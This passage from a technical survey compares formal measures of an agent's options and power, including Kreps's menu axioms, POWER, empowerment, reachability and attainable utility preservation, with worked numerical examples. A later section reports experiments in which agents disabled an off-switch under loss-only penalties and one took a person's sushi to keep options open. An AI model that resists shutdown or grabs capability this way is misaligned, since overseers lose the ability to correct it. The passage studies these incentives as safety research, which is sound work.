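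Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, derive counting in another way. They ask which complete ranking of menus is closest to the incomplete ranking by containment. To measure the distance between two rankings, they take every possible shortlist of menus, find the menus on it that each ranking leaves unbeaten, and count the disagreements. Ranking menus by the number of items minimises this distance. The distance treats every disagreement alike, so the result is a good reason to count if nothing is known about the items, but a poor guide for someone who knows that they love steak and never eat cabbage.

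### POWER as an expected best choice

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes how formal work on freedom of choice developed largely apart from formal work on power, and proposes a common framework for both in games with several players. POWER and Kreps's formula are also closely connected. The match below comes from comparing their definitions, not from a published theorem.

Take a state s of an MDP. For each visit distribution available there, remove the initial visit to s and rescale the rest so that the visits sum to 1. Let M(s) be the set of results. The definition of POWER in Turner and colleagues then becomes

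POWER(s, γ) = average over reward functions R of [ max over x in M(s) of the sum over states y of x(y)R(y) ].

If there are finitely many reward functions, this is Kreps's formula with the following substitutions:

| Kreps's theory | POWER |
|---|---|
| Item | Visit distribution, without the initial visit |
| Menu | All such distributions available at a state |
| Subjective state | Reward function |
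| Utility of an item in a subjective state | Probability of the reward function × reward collected |

If the distribution over reward functions is continuous, the average is an integral instead of a sum, but the argument for the axioms still works. If adding some futures leaves the average unchanged, they can improve the optimum only for a set of reward functions with probability zero. Adding them after the agent gains other futures will therefore still leave the average unchanged.

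The second axiom applies to an example from the previous section, in which an agent at R₁ could stay there, go back and forth between R₁ and R₂, or settle at R₂. Going back and forth is never better than both of the others, because the agent does at least as well by settling in the state with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution "dominated". Removing it leaves POWER at R₁ at 2/3, and removing it would still make no difference if R₁ gained an exit to a third state. But if staying at R₁ were the agent's only other option, being able to go back and forth would raise its POWER from 1/2 to about 0.59, because going back and forth, like pasta, is a compromise that adds value only when better specialised options are missing.

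Suppose each goal puts a reward of 1 on one of n terminal states and 0 on the others, and all n goals are equally likely. An agent with k of these states as its exits succeeds with probability k/n, so its POWER is again a count of exits, with each exit adding 1/n. Room A then has a POWER of 2/3 and room B a POWER of 1. When rewards were independent and uniform, room A also had 2/3, but room B had only 3/4. The library added less in that case because a good garden or street could partly make up for its absence.

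The match depends on the order of events. Kreps's diner books the restaurant, then discovers a taste, and then orders. POWER likewise scores a state before the goal is known, and the agent learns its goal before it acts. If the occupant of room A had to pick a door without knowing the rewards, its best expected reward would be 1/2 instead of 2/3. This difference is the value of flexibility, and it exists only because the agent learns its goal before choosing.

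POWER is closer in one respect to the theory of Dekel and colleagues than to Kreps's. In Kreps's formula, U can assign any number to any item in any subjective state. In POWER, a reward function assigns numbers to the states of the MDP, and the utility of a future must be the sum of these numbers weighted by visits. The utility of a random mixture of two futures is then the average of their utilities, as in expected-utility theory.

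The ambiguity about probabilities also applies to POWER. Suppose an agent has two possible goals, each with probability 1/2. Its POWER at every state would be the same if the first goal had probability 1/4 and twice the rewards, and the second had probability 3/4 and rewards one third smaller. A distribution over reward functions therefore combines how likely each goal is with how much it counts, and one cannot separate the two using POWER scores alone. Treating the distribution purely as a forecast of the agent's goals also requires a common scale for their rewards.

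The match does not prove that anyone who accepts Kreps's axioms must use POWER to measure power. The axioms apply to every menu one can form from a set of items, but an MDP supplies only one menu per state. The theorem also concerns only the ranking, so it gives no reason to prefer POWER to its square root or to an average over a different set of goals.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also treats goals much as Kreps treats subjective states. One of their axioms requires that when a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is must not affect which situation ranks higher. Such conditions allow a measure to add up a separate contribution from each goal. Another axiom favours reliability by requiring power to increase when attainability moves from a harder goal to an easier one. One certain goal then counts for more than two goals with a probability of 1/2 each, although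 a plain average would rank the two cases equally. Squaring each probability before adding has this effect, because it gives 1 in the first case and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in the second.

Squaring is compatible with Kreps's form, since the option that makes a goal most likely also gives the highest squared probability. The measure's model of actual behaviour can take it outside that form, because people may fail to choose the best option for their goal.

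### When a useless option becomes useful

The second axiom is less obvious than the first. It is about menus from which the customer takes a single item, so it doesn't apply to a shop's stock when the customer may buy several things. For example, a torch and batteries are useless separately, but a shop that sells both offers something that neither item provides alone. The menu for this customer should list the possible purchases, and "torch with batteries" is one of them only if the shop sells both.

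The same confusion can arise between actions and futures. Suppose a builder can add two doors, the first from room A into an empty passage and the second from the passage to the library. Rewards are independent and uniform in the garden, the street and the library, and zero everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Adding either door alone leaves POWER at 0.667, because the first leads only to the empty passage and the occupant can't reach the second. Adding both raises it to about 0.727. The second axiom holds for futures, because the trip through both doors to the library is a new future that neither door makes available by itself. POWER would violate the axiom if we treated doors as menu items.

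Menus can also carry information. A diner who doubts the kitchen's skill might order salmon whenever the choice is salmon or steak, but switch to steak if frogs' legs also appear, taking them as a sign that the chef is skilled. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner like this in 1957. For this diner, steak adds nothing to a menu of salmon but does add something to a menu of salmon and frogs' legs, which violates the axiom. One could try to avoid the violation by treating steak from a skilled chef as a different item from steak from an unknown one, but then the arrival of frogs' legs replaces the old items instead of adding to them, and the new menu no longer contains the old one.

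Measures that value something besides the item finally chosen can also violate the second axiom. Suppose a planner scores a set of building sites by the distance between the two that are farthest apart. Two sites lie 10 km apart on an east–west road. Adding a site 6 km north of their midpoint leaves the score at 10, because the new site is only about 7.8 km from each of them. Adding a site 6 km south of the midpoint instead also leaves the score at 10. Adding both raises it to 12, the distance between the two new sites. The score never falls when a site is added, so it satisfies the weak inclusion axiom, but it isn't an expected best choice. A planner who will build on only one site gains nothing from the distance between two others, though one who values variety for its own sake could reasonably reject the second axiom.

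Empowerment can also violate the second axiom when actions have noisy results, because an action's contribution to channel capacity depends on how well an observer can tell its results apart from those of the other actions.

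## When does empowerment respect inclusion?

Empowerment satisfies the weak inclusion axiom because it is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, taken over all action probabilities. If the agent gains a new action and its old actions keep their results, it can give the new action a probability of zero and choose among the old ones as before, so the maximum cannot fall. If the action probabilities are fixed instead, adding an action can lower the mutual information.

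The same argument applies to empowerment over n steps, where each "action" is a sequence of n actions. If the only change to an environment is an added option, every old sequence is still available and still has the same results, so empowerment can't fall for any n.

### Options that mix other options

Room C, with its revolving door, has no actions in common with room A, although all of its futures are among room A's if we count mixtures. The argument about zero probabilities doesn't cover this case, but a result about communication channels does.

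A channel is a list of inputs, each with a probability distribution over outputs. The actions at a state and the readings they lead to form a channel. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, calls one channel input-degraded from another if randomising the inputs of the second can simulate the first. Nasser proves that this happens exactly when every output distribution of the first channel is a mixture of output distributions of the second. If the output is the next state, this condition is next-step containment with mixtures.

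An input-degraded channel never has a higher capacity than the channel it is degraded from. An agent with the better channel can imitate any action a of the worse one by drawing one of its own actions, a′, with suitable probabilities. The reading then depends on a only through a′, so it carries no more information about a than about a′, which is at most the better channel's capacity. The same holds for longer sequences, because an agent that can match the distribution over next states can follow the rest of any sequence from there.

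Nasser also describes the order in terms of games. A player sees a symbol and chooses an input, then receives a payoff that depends on the symbol and the output. One channel is input-degraded from another exactly when the second offers at least as high a best average payoff in every such game. If the symbol is a goal that the agent learns before acting, the best average payoff is the expected payoff of the agent's best choice. The theorem is therefore a one-step counterpart of Oberman's result that containment is equivalent to higher optimal value for every goal.

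Claude Shannon proposed a looser order in 1958. In *Analytical and Numerical Characterizations of Shannon Ordering for Discrete Memoryless Channels*, Zhang and Tepedelenlioğlu (2013) restate his definition, under which one channel includes another if the first can simulate the second when its inputs and outputs are randomised. Nasser (2017), in *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels*, adds that the sender and receiver may share the randomness, for example by both seeing the same coin toss. Any code for the included channel then has a counterpart for the including channel with the same rate and no more errors, so the including channel has at least as much capacity. Blurring an agent's sensor therefore can't raise its empowerment.

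Randomising outputs makes sense for an engineer, who can process a signal after it arrives, but an agent usually can't process the outcomes of its actions in the same way. Renaming outputs is one kind of processing, so Shannon's order treats locked prison cells as though they were the options in room A. A room with doors to three such cells therefore includes room A. Empowerment follows this order and gives the room with the cells 1.58 bits and room A only 1 bit.

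Capacity also ranks pairs that Shannon's order leaves unranked. Suppose a room has two doors, one marked "garden" and the other "street". Each door leads to the place on its sign with probability 0.9 and to the other place with probability 0.1. A second room has doors with the same signs, but each leads to the place on its sign with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a hallway with no way out. The first room is a binary symmetric channel, and the second is a binary erasure channel. According to Zhang and Tepedelenlioğlu, the erasure channel includes the symmetric channel only if its failure probability is at most twice the symmetric channel's error probability, and the symmetric channel includes the erasure channel only if that error probability is zero. Here 0.3 is more than twice 0.1, and 0.1 is not zero, so neither channel includes the other.

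Empowerment is 0.53 bits in the first room and 0.70 in the second, because someone who finds the agent in the hallway knows that the door failed. But an agent that wants to reach the garden succeeds more often in the first room. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is higher in the first room (0.633) than in the second (0.617), and the inclusion axiom allows either ranking.

### When a new option raises capacity

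To find out whether an added action raises empowerment strictly, we need to measure how far its outcome distribution r is from another distribution q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does this:

D(r‖q) = sum over outcomes y of r(y) log₂[r(y)/q(y)].

It is zero if the two distributions are equal, positive otherwise, and infinite if r gives some probability to an outcome that q rules out.

Write Wₐ for the outcome distribution of action a. If the agent picks actions with probabilities p, let q_p be the resulting distribution of outcomes. For any distribution q,

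sum over actions of p(a) D(Wₐ‖q) = I(A; S′) + D(q_p‖q).

The last term is never negative, so for any q, the mutual information is at most the average divergence of the actions from q.

Let C be the current capacity and q* the distribution of outcomes when the agent achieves it. Every action that the agent then uses has divergence C from q*, and no other available action has a larger one. If one did, the agent could gain information by using it more often. C is therefore like the radius of the smallest circle that encloses a set of points, with q* as its centre. The comparison is loose, because divergence isn't a true distance, but it suggests the right test. **An added action with outcome distribution r raises capacity exactly when D(r‖q*) is greater than C.**

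If r is no further from q* than C, then neither is any other action, and the identity with q = q* limits the mutual information to C for all action probabilities. If r is further away, let the agent use the new action with a small probability ε and scale down its other action probabilities to make room. Call the new distribution of outcomes q_ε. By the identity, the old actions still have an average divergence of at least C from q_ε, so the mutual information is at least

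(1 − ε)C + εD(r‖q_ε).

As ε shrinks, q_ε approaches q*, and D(r‖q_ε) eventually exceeds C. The whole expression is then greater than C as well.

In room A, q* gives the garden and the street probability 1/2 each, and C is 1 bit. The test gives these results for four possible new doors:

| New door leads to | Divergence from q* | Empowerment with the door |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 1 |
| Garden or street, 1/2 each | 0 | 1 |
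| Library | Infinite | 1.58 |
| Garden with probability 0.9, library with 0.1 | Infinite | 1.03 |

Neither of the first two doors adds a future if mixtures of existing outcomes count as already available, because the second garden door duplicates an outcome and the occupant could already toss a coin. The last door raises empowerment, though only slightly, because any chance of a previously impossible outcome raises it.

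The test also shows how empowerment can violate the strict form of the axiom. An action that is not a mixture of the existing ones may still be close enough to q* that adding it does not increase empowerment.

### Failing Kreps's second axiom

The next example has this property and also violates Kreps's second axiom, under which an option that adds nothing to a menu must still add nothing when the menu grows. The numbers are derived from the definition of capacity, not taken from a published result.

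Suppose there are three outcomes. Menu A contains two actions, with outcome probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Menu B contains one, with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Using A's two actions equally often achieves capacity, so q* is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and capacity is about 0.447 bits. The action in B diverges from q* by only 0.064 bits, so adding it to A leaves capacity unchanged.

No mixture of A's actions can imitate B, because all of A's actions give outcome 3 a probability of exactly 0.1. An agent that wants outcome 3 is therefore better off with B available. With independent uniform rewards and terminal outcomes, adding B raises POWER from 0.617 to 0.619.

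Now give the agent two more actions, one that always produces outcome 1 and one that always produces outcome 2. By themselves they provide 1 bit. The agent can do slightly better by occasionally using a noisy action, because outcome 3 can then serve as a third signal. Let x be the total probability of outcome 3, and let h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) be the uncertainty about whether it occurs. By symmetry, the agent should make outcomes 1 and 2 equally likely. The best mutual information for a given x is then

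1 + h(x) − 10.22x if the noisy actions come from A,
1 + h(x) − 8.61x if the noisy action comes from B.

The last term in each line is the information lost because noisy actions have uncertain results. B loses less for each appearance of outcome 3, since it produces that outcome twice as often as the actions in A. For any positive c, the highest value of h(x) − cx is log₂(1 + 2⁻ᶜ), so the capacities are

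log₂(2 + 0.8⁸ × 0.1²) ≈ 1.0012 bits without B,
log₂(2 + 0.4⁴ × 0.2) ≈ 1.0037 bits with B.

With B available, the agent uses it about 1.3% of the time and ignores the noisy actions in A. Adding B to A did not change empowerment, but adding it to the larger menu raises empowerment by about 0.0025 bits. This increase is tiny, but Kreps's theorem concerns rankings, so any increase violates the axiom. No collection of possible tastes can make the expected value of the best choice rank these menus as empowerment does.

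The two certain actions move q*, the centre of the circle. The probability of outcome 3 under q* falls from 0.1 to less than 0.001, and B's divergence from q* rises from 0.064 bits to 1.32 bits, which is more than the new capacity. Scoring building sites by the greatest distance between them violated the axiom in a similar way, because the value of a new site depended on where the others were.

The example depends on noise. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks menus by their number of distinct outcomes, which is equivalent to ranking them by the expected value of the best available choice. With noise, empowerment is higher when an agent's actions are easier to tell apart by their outcomes, so an action can increase empowerment even if it is a poor way to reach any particular outcome.

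### Control over a whole course of events

Because n-step empowerment measures only the agent's control over where it is after n steps, it can leave out options even in a world without noise. Turner and colleagues describe two states with the same empowerment at every n, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way.

A walking trip has these features. On the first day, the walker passes through either a forest or a valley. On the second, the walker arrives at either an inn or a campsite and stays there. In the first version of the trip, the forest leads only to the inn and the valley only to the campsite. The second version adds paths from the forest to the campsite and from the valley to the inn.

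In both versions, the walker can be in either of two places after one or more steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But a walker who wants to see the forest and sleep at the campsite can do both only in the second version. The extra paths add visit distributions and remove none, so empowerment again violates the strict form. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER rises from 0.651 to 0.667.

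Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole trajectory of states might repair empowerment. They restrict the agent to stationary policies, which take the same action every time the agent is in the same state. The first version of the trip allows two trajectories and the second allows four, so the repaired measure is 1 bit for the first and 2 bits for the second. They still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because it uses optimal value.

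Limiting the agent to stationary policies keeps the measure finite. Otherwise, an agent that can stay or move at every step could produce more distinct trajectories as the horizon grew. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the capacity is at most the logarithm of their number. Adding an action keeps all the old policies available, so the repaired measure also satisfies the weak axiom.

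The repair has a drawback, since it counts every distinguishable route as an option. For the agent at R₁ in the earlier example, trajectory capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Removing the back-and-forth route between R₁ and R₂ lowers it to 1 bit but leaves POWER unchanged. The repair also doesn't remove the disagreement over the leaky and split environments, whose visit distributions can be identical. Trajectory capacity is 1 bit in the leaky version and 0.32 bits in the split one.

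The suggestion also changes what the agent chooses. In ordinary n-step empowerment, the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions and can't react to what happens, whereas a policy is a plan that responds to events. For example, suppose a revolving door sends people into one of two corridors with equal probability. The first corridor has a left-hand door to the garden, and the second has a left-hand door to the street. A builder then adds a right-hand door to each, leading to the street from the first corridor and to the garden from the second.

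If the agent must choose in advance, "left" and "right" each lead to the garden or the street with equal probability. Empowerment is zero at every n, before and after the builder's work. An agent that can look around before choosing a door can now reach whichever place it wants. The capacity from its policies to its final location rises from zero to 1 bit, and POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.65 under the same assumptions as for the walking trip. Ordinary empowerment still satisfies the weak axiom here, but a door that is useful only to an agent that can adapt does not increase it.

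Recording the trajectory doesn't solve this problem unless the agent can also respond to events. An observer who sees both the corridor and the final place can work out whether the agent chose "left" or "right", so even fixed sequences carry 1 bit. But the agent still can't use a fixed sequence to guarantee that it reaches the garden.

### A bound based on goals

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. They do, however, prove a link between empowerment and their own measure. Suppose a person makes a single choice among several actions, each of which leads to one of k final states with known probabilities. For each final state, the person has one possible goal, which is to reach it. A fully rational person takes the action most likely to attain the goal. If m(y) is the highest probability with which any action leads to state y,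 their measure becomes

log₂ of the sum over final states y of m(y)^ζ,

where ζ controls how strongly the measure favours reliable goals. This ignores any discount for the single step of delay. The theorem states that when ζ = 1, the result is at least as high as the person's empowerment.

Capacity is at most log₂ Z, where Z is the sum of the m(y). To prove this, let q(y) = m(y)/Z. No action gives y a probability above m(y), so Wₐ(y)/q(y) is at most Z, and every action's divergence from q is at most log₂ Z. By the earlier identity, capacity can't exceed the largest of these divergences.

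Applied to the menus that broke Kreps's axiom, the two measures compare as follows:

| Menu | Empowerment (bits) | Z | log₂ Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.447 | 1.7 | 0.766 |
| A and B | 0.447 | 1.8 | 0.848 |
| A and the two certain actions | 1.001 | 2.1 | 1.070 |
| A, B and the two certain actions | 1.004 | 2.2 | 1.138 |

B adds 0.1 to Z both times, because it raises the best chance of reaching outcome 3 from 0.1 to 0.2. Z is the sum, over goals, of the best available chance of success, so it has the form of an expected best choice and satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. Log Z ranks option sets the same way, so it satisfies them too. The bound therefore means that empowerment, which breaks one of the axioms, is at most log Z, which satisfies both. The two are equal when all k outcomes are available with certainty.

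The bound on ordinary empowerment doesn't extend to ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer. Menu A then scores log₂(0.64 + 0.64 + 0.01), or about 0.37 bits, which is less than its empowerment of 0.447. For larger values of ζ, the theorem instead bounds an adjusted form of empowerment, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the remaining uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known.

The theorem also assumes that the person never makes mistakes. Suppose the occupant of room A walks through the intended door only 90% of the time. With ζ = 1, the goal-based measure falls to log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. Empowerment stays at 1 bit because it depends on where the doors lead, not on how well the occupant chooses between them.

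## When do reachability and attainable-utility measures respect inclusion?

Z in the bound on empowerment is the sum of the agent's best chances of reaching each final state. Reachability measures do much the same in environments where reaching a state may take many steps, and they satisfy the weak inclusion axiom for the same reason. But they can violate it if they count the state the agent already occupies or divide by the number of states in the model.

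### Counting reachable states

The simplest reachability measure counts the states that the agent can reach, including its present one. If every state reachable from s′ is also reachable from s, the count at s is at least as high, and it is higher if s can also reach a state that s′ cannot. The count therefore satisfies both forms of the axiom by definition, as long as a "future" means a reachable state. However, it can fail the next-step containment test, and the delay example showed why that test is better.

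### One goal for each target

The discounted reachability of a state is the optimal value of the task of reaching it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat each target state y as a task that gives a reward of 1 on arrival and then ends. An agent that arrives after N steps receives a discounted reward of γᵣᴺ, so its best policy reaches y as soon and as surely as possible.

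Suppose we count only arrivals from the first step onward:

Reach⁺(x; y) = γᵣ × max over actions of E[ Reach(next state; y) ].

If the next-step distributions at s include all those at s′, the maximum at s is taken over a larger set, so Reach⁺(s; y) is at least as high as Reach⁺(s′; y). This holds for every target y, so it also holds for any sum over targets with fixed nonnegative weights. For a single choice of next step, such a sum has the form of Kreps's expected best choice, with targets in place of tastes.

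The strict form can fail because a list of single targets leaves out goals about the route. On the walking trip in the previous section, the forest and the valley are one step from the start, and the inn and the campsite are two. The extra paths add options but change none of these distances, so every target remains exactly as reachable from the start.

Krakovna and colleagues expect single-state tasks to cover most complex ones. In their example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that involves both. This works because one state can include both intact vases, but the state "at the campsite" does not record how the walker got there. A model with separate states for arriving through the forest and arriving through the valley would capture the new paths.

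### Credit for the present state

The original definition sets the reachability of a state from itself to 1. This is the only difference between Reach and Reach⁺, but it can reverse a ranking.

Take four states. From s′ the agent can go only to t. From s it can go to t or to a terminal state u. The only exit from t leads to s, and nothing leads to s′. The agent at s has every next step that the agent at s′ has, and one more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachabilities are:

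| Target | Reach from s | Reach from s′ | Reach⁺ from s | Reach⁺ from s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Total | 2.80 | 3.44 | 2.61 | 2.44 |

Average reachability violates the weak axiom under next-step containment, since it is 0.70 at s and 0.86 at s′. The agent at s′ gets a full point for already being there, which it cannot bring about because it can never return to s′ after leaving. Counting only from the first step onward removes that point and restores the order, much as POWER removes the reward of the starting state. Without discounting, the totals are 3 at s and 4 at s′, which are also the numbers of reachable states. Counting from the first step makes both totals 3.

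If all targets have equal weight, this failure requires a route from s′ to s. Each state's score includes one point for the state itself, and these points cancel out unless the score of s′ also includes some credit for being able to reach s. Heitzig and Potham likewise treat a goal as fully attained if the person is already there, but they assume that the environment has no cycles. This rules out a route from s′ to s, because otherwise the agent at s could take the same first step and return to s. For a fully rational person with one possible goal per state, their measure therefore ranks the two states correctly.

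Unequal weights can cause the failure even when the agent cannot return to a state it has left. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that can stay at x₀ or move to x₁, where it must remain. They find that an agent rewarded for weighted reachability prefers to stay if the weight on x₀ exceeds (1 − γ) times the weight on x₁, which is also the condition for x₀ to score higher than x₁. With weights of 0.05 on x₀ and 0.95 on x₁ and a discount factor γ of 0.9, x₀ scores 0.905 and x₁ scores 0.95, although the agent has one more choice at x₀. If counting starts from the first step, x₀ scores 0.9 and x₁ scores 0.855.

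None of this affects the comparison of room A before and after a builder adds a door, because the occupant gets the same point for being in room A both times.

### Dividing by the number of states

Dividing a total by the number of states doesn't change rankings within one environment, because the divisor is the same everywhere. But when two environments have different numbers of states, the one with the higher total can have the lower average.

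Suppose a model contains only room A, the garden and the street, and the occupant can reach all three. A builder then adds a door to a library with two storerooms that nobody can open. The occupant has gained an option and lost none, but the reachable fraction falls from 3/3 to 4/6. The discounted average, counted from the first step with a discount factor of 0.9, also falls, from 1.8/3 = 0.6 to 2.7/6 = 0.45. The discounted total rises from 1.8 to 2.7, as it should.

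Adding a place lowers the average reachability if the new place is less reachable than the average of the others. This is clearest when the occupant can't reach it at all, but it can also happen when the occupant can reach it only slowly or unreliably. One remedy is to fix the list of targets before comparing environments, and another is to use the total instead of the average. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining must leave the person's power unchanged, which rules out dividing by the number of goals.

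Totals have their own drawback, since they depend on how finely the model divides the world. If the model treats the library with its lamp on and the library with its lamp off as different states, a count of states includes the library twice. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, so "be in the library" can be a single goal whether the lamp is on or off. Someone still has to choose the goals, and Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one.

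Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The weak axiom still holds as long as the weights stay fixed. If the weights have to sum to 1 and the list of states grows, the old states lose weight and the problem returns.

### Measures of ability and penalties for changing it

Designers often want an agent to do its task without altering much else, and two well-known penalties for this purpose use measures of ability. Relative reachability, described earlier, averages the agent's losses of reachability against a baseline and ignores its gains. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, propose a penalty that counts both. They pick a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random reward functions, and define

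Penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i, meaning the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i optimally. The agent receives its task reward minus the rescaled penalty. Attainable utility for each goal is an optimal value, so the argument about larger sets also applies to it. Both terms start from s, so the current state's reward cancels out.

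Suppose a locksmith is about to leave room A and will not return. The occupant can have him open a door to the library, seal the street door, do both, or do nothing. The garden, the street and the library each have one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there. With a discount factor of 0.9, being able to go to a place from the next step onward is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Relative reachability covers the same three places.

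| Action | Change in average reachability | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the library | +0.3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Seal the street | −0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.3 | 16.2 |

A penalty describes a change from a baseline, while the axioms concern how much an agent can do from where it is, so a low penalty should not be read as high power. If we read the penalties that way, both would seem defective. Opening the library increases the attainable utility penalty, which would contradict the weak axiom, and leaves the relative reachability penalty unchanged, which would contradict the strict one.

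Krakovna and colleagues separate the two by writing both penalties in a common form:

Penalty = sum over x of wₓ × f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(present state) ).

Each Vₓ measures one ability, such as reaching a certain state or collecting a certain reward, and wₓ is its weight. The function f converts a difference in ability into a penalty. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), which penalizes only losses, and attainable utility preservation uses f(d) = |d|, which penalizes both losses and gains. Either function can be used with either kind of ability. The inclusion axiom constrains Vₓ but not the choice of f.

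The last row of the table shows why the penalties compare abilities one at a time. The occupant has lost access to the street but gained access to the library, so average reachability is unchanged, and a penalty on a drop in that average would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection to penalising a drop in empowerment. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt in place of a dish of sushi might keep the same empowerment, so it would receive no penalty when the vase breaks at the end of the belt.

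Rewarding ability directly has a different problem. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who eats it if it arrives. An agent rewarded for the average reachability of future states takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it makes some future tasks impossible. More does remain possible while the sushi is uneaten, but the designers did not want the agent to preserve that possibility by taking the person's food. They changed the reward so that, in deterministic environments, the agent receives for each target the lower of two reachabilities, one from its current state and one from the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. The agent then gets no extra reward for keeping more options open than inaction would have, and the exact version of the agent left the sushi alone.

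### Why charge an agent for gaining options?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains looks odd, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at the goal its designers had in mind. They do so because the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. If the agent will be shut down unless it interferes, then avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utilities above the baseline, because a shut-down agent can attain nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize this interference.

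One test used a small grid environment where the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The agent left the switch alone under the full attainable-utility method, but disabled it under relative reachability and under a variant that penalised only decreases in attainable utility. That variant did as well as the full method in the other four environments.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when the baseline was doing nothing from the start. With both penalties, agents disabled the switch when only losses counted, but not when all changes counted. The pattern did not hold in another test environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warn that penalizing gains can hinder improvements that people want. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility preservation,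 still penalizes gains on the grounds that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

A penalty can discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch only if the underlying measure gives a higher score to an agent that can still act than to one that can't. Otherwise, the options the agent gains add nothing to the penalty. Even with a sound measure, the penalty can be too small if the comparison comes too early. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it now incurs a penalty of only 1, although staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor in their experiments. Their planning agents avoid this problem by comparing what remains attainable after several further steps of doing nothing.

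On the podcast AXRP, Turner says he worries more about very capable agents taking power from people than about them breaking vases. He raises the idea of penalising a large increase in an agent's ability to pursue its main goal without penalising ordinary progress on the task, though he doubts there is a clean way to do this by maximising a utility function.

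## Why does averaging over options break the axiom?

Adding a library with two locked storerooms lowered average reachability because the average then covered more places. Other measures of choice also take averages, and whether they satisfy the inclusion axiom depends on what they average over. POWER averages over goals, after taking the best option for each one. An added option can only raise those maxima or leave them unchanged, so their average can't fall. Some measures average over the options themselves instead:

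Over goals: average over goals R of [ max over options x of value(x, R) ]
Over options: sum over options x of w(x) × value(x), where the weights w(x) sum to 1

When an average over options gives weight to a new option, it takes that weight from the old ones. The score need not fall if the agent can set the new option's weight to zero. But if the formula fixes that weight above zero, adding a poor option can lower the score even though the agent never has to use it.

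### Equally likely actions

Suppose we skip the maximisation in empowerment and treat all the doors in a room as equally likely. Room A still scores 1 bit, because equal probabilities already maximise the score there. A builder then adds a door that leads to the garden or the street on the toss of a coin. The two destinations remain equally likely overall, so there is still 1 bit of uncertainty about where the occupant goes. But the occupant now uses the new door a third of the time, and knowing that they chose it tells us nothing about where they end up. The mutual information between door and destination therefore falls to 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67 bits.

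Duplicating a door also lowers the score. With two garden doors and one street door, the occupant reaches the garden with probability 2/3, and the uncertainty about the destination falls to 0.92 bits.

| Doors in the room | Mutual information, doors equally likely (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Garden, street | 1 | 1 |
| Garden, street, coin toss | 0.67 | 1 |
| Two garden, one street | 0.92 | 1 |
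| Two garden, two street | 1 | 1 |
| Garden, street, library | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Eight coin-toss doors would reduce the score to 0.2 bits. Capacity never falls, because the occupant can ignore the additions.

Finding the best probabilities can take a lot of computation, which gives researchers a practical reason to fix them anyway. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) computes three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi with six actions, which requires finding the best probabilities for 216 action sequences. Ten steps would produce about 60 million sequences.

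*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures empowerment using the probabilities with which an agent actually chooses its actions. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent encounters. Song and colleagues train a neural network to estimate this from text records of the agent's behaviour, without using goals or rewards. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

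In one comparison, an agent enclosed by fixed boxes had very low effective empowerment, while one enclosed by boxes it could push had much more. But the definition doesn't guarantee that adding options raises the score. Suppose an agent divides its choices evenly between two tools that produce different results. It then gains a third tool that suits every task better, and uses only that one. Its action no longer varies, so the mutual information at that choice falls to zero, although the agent can still use the other two tools.

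That is less of a problem for Song and colleagues, who want to evaluate an agent's general capability. When they made the puzzles harder, effective empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and the agents' rewards fell too. An evaluator may well want a lower score for an agent that fails to use its options. Ordinary empowerment, as Salge and colleagues describe it, measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that potential.

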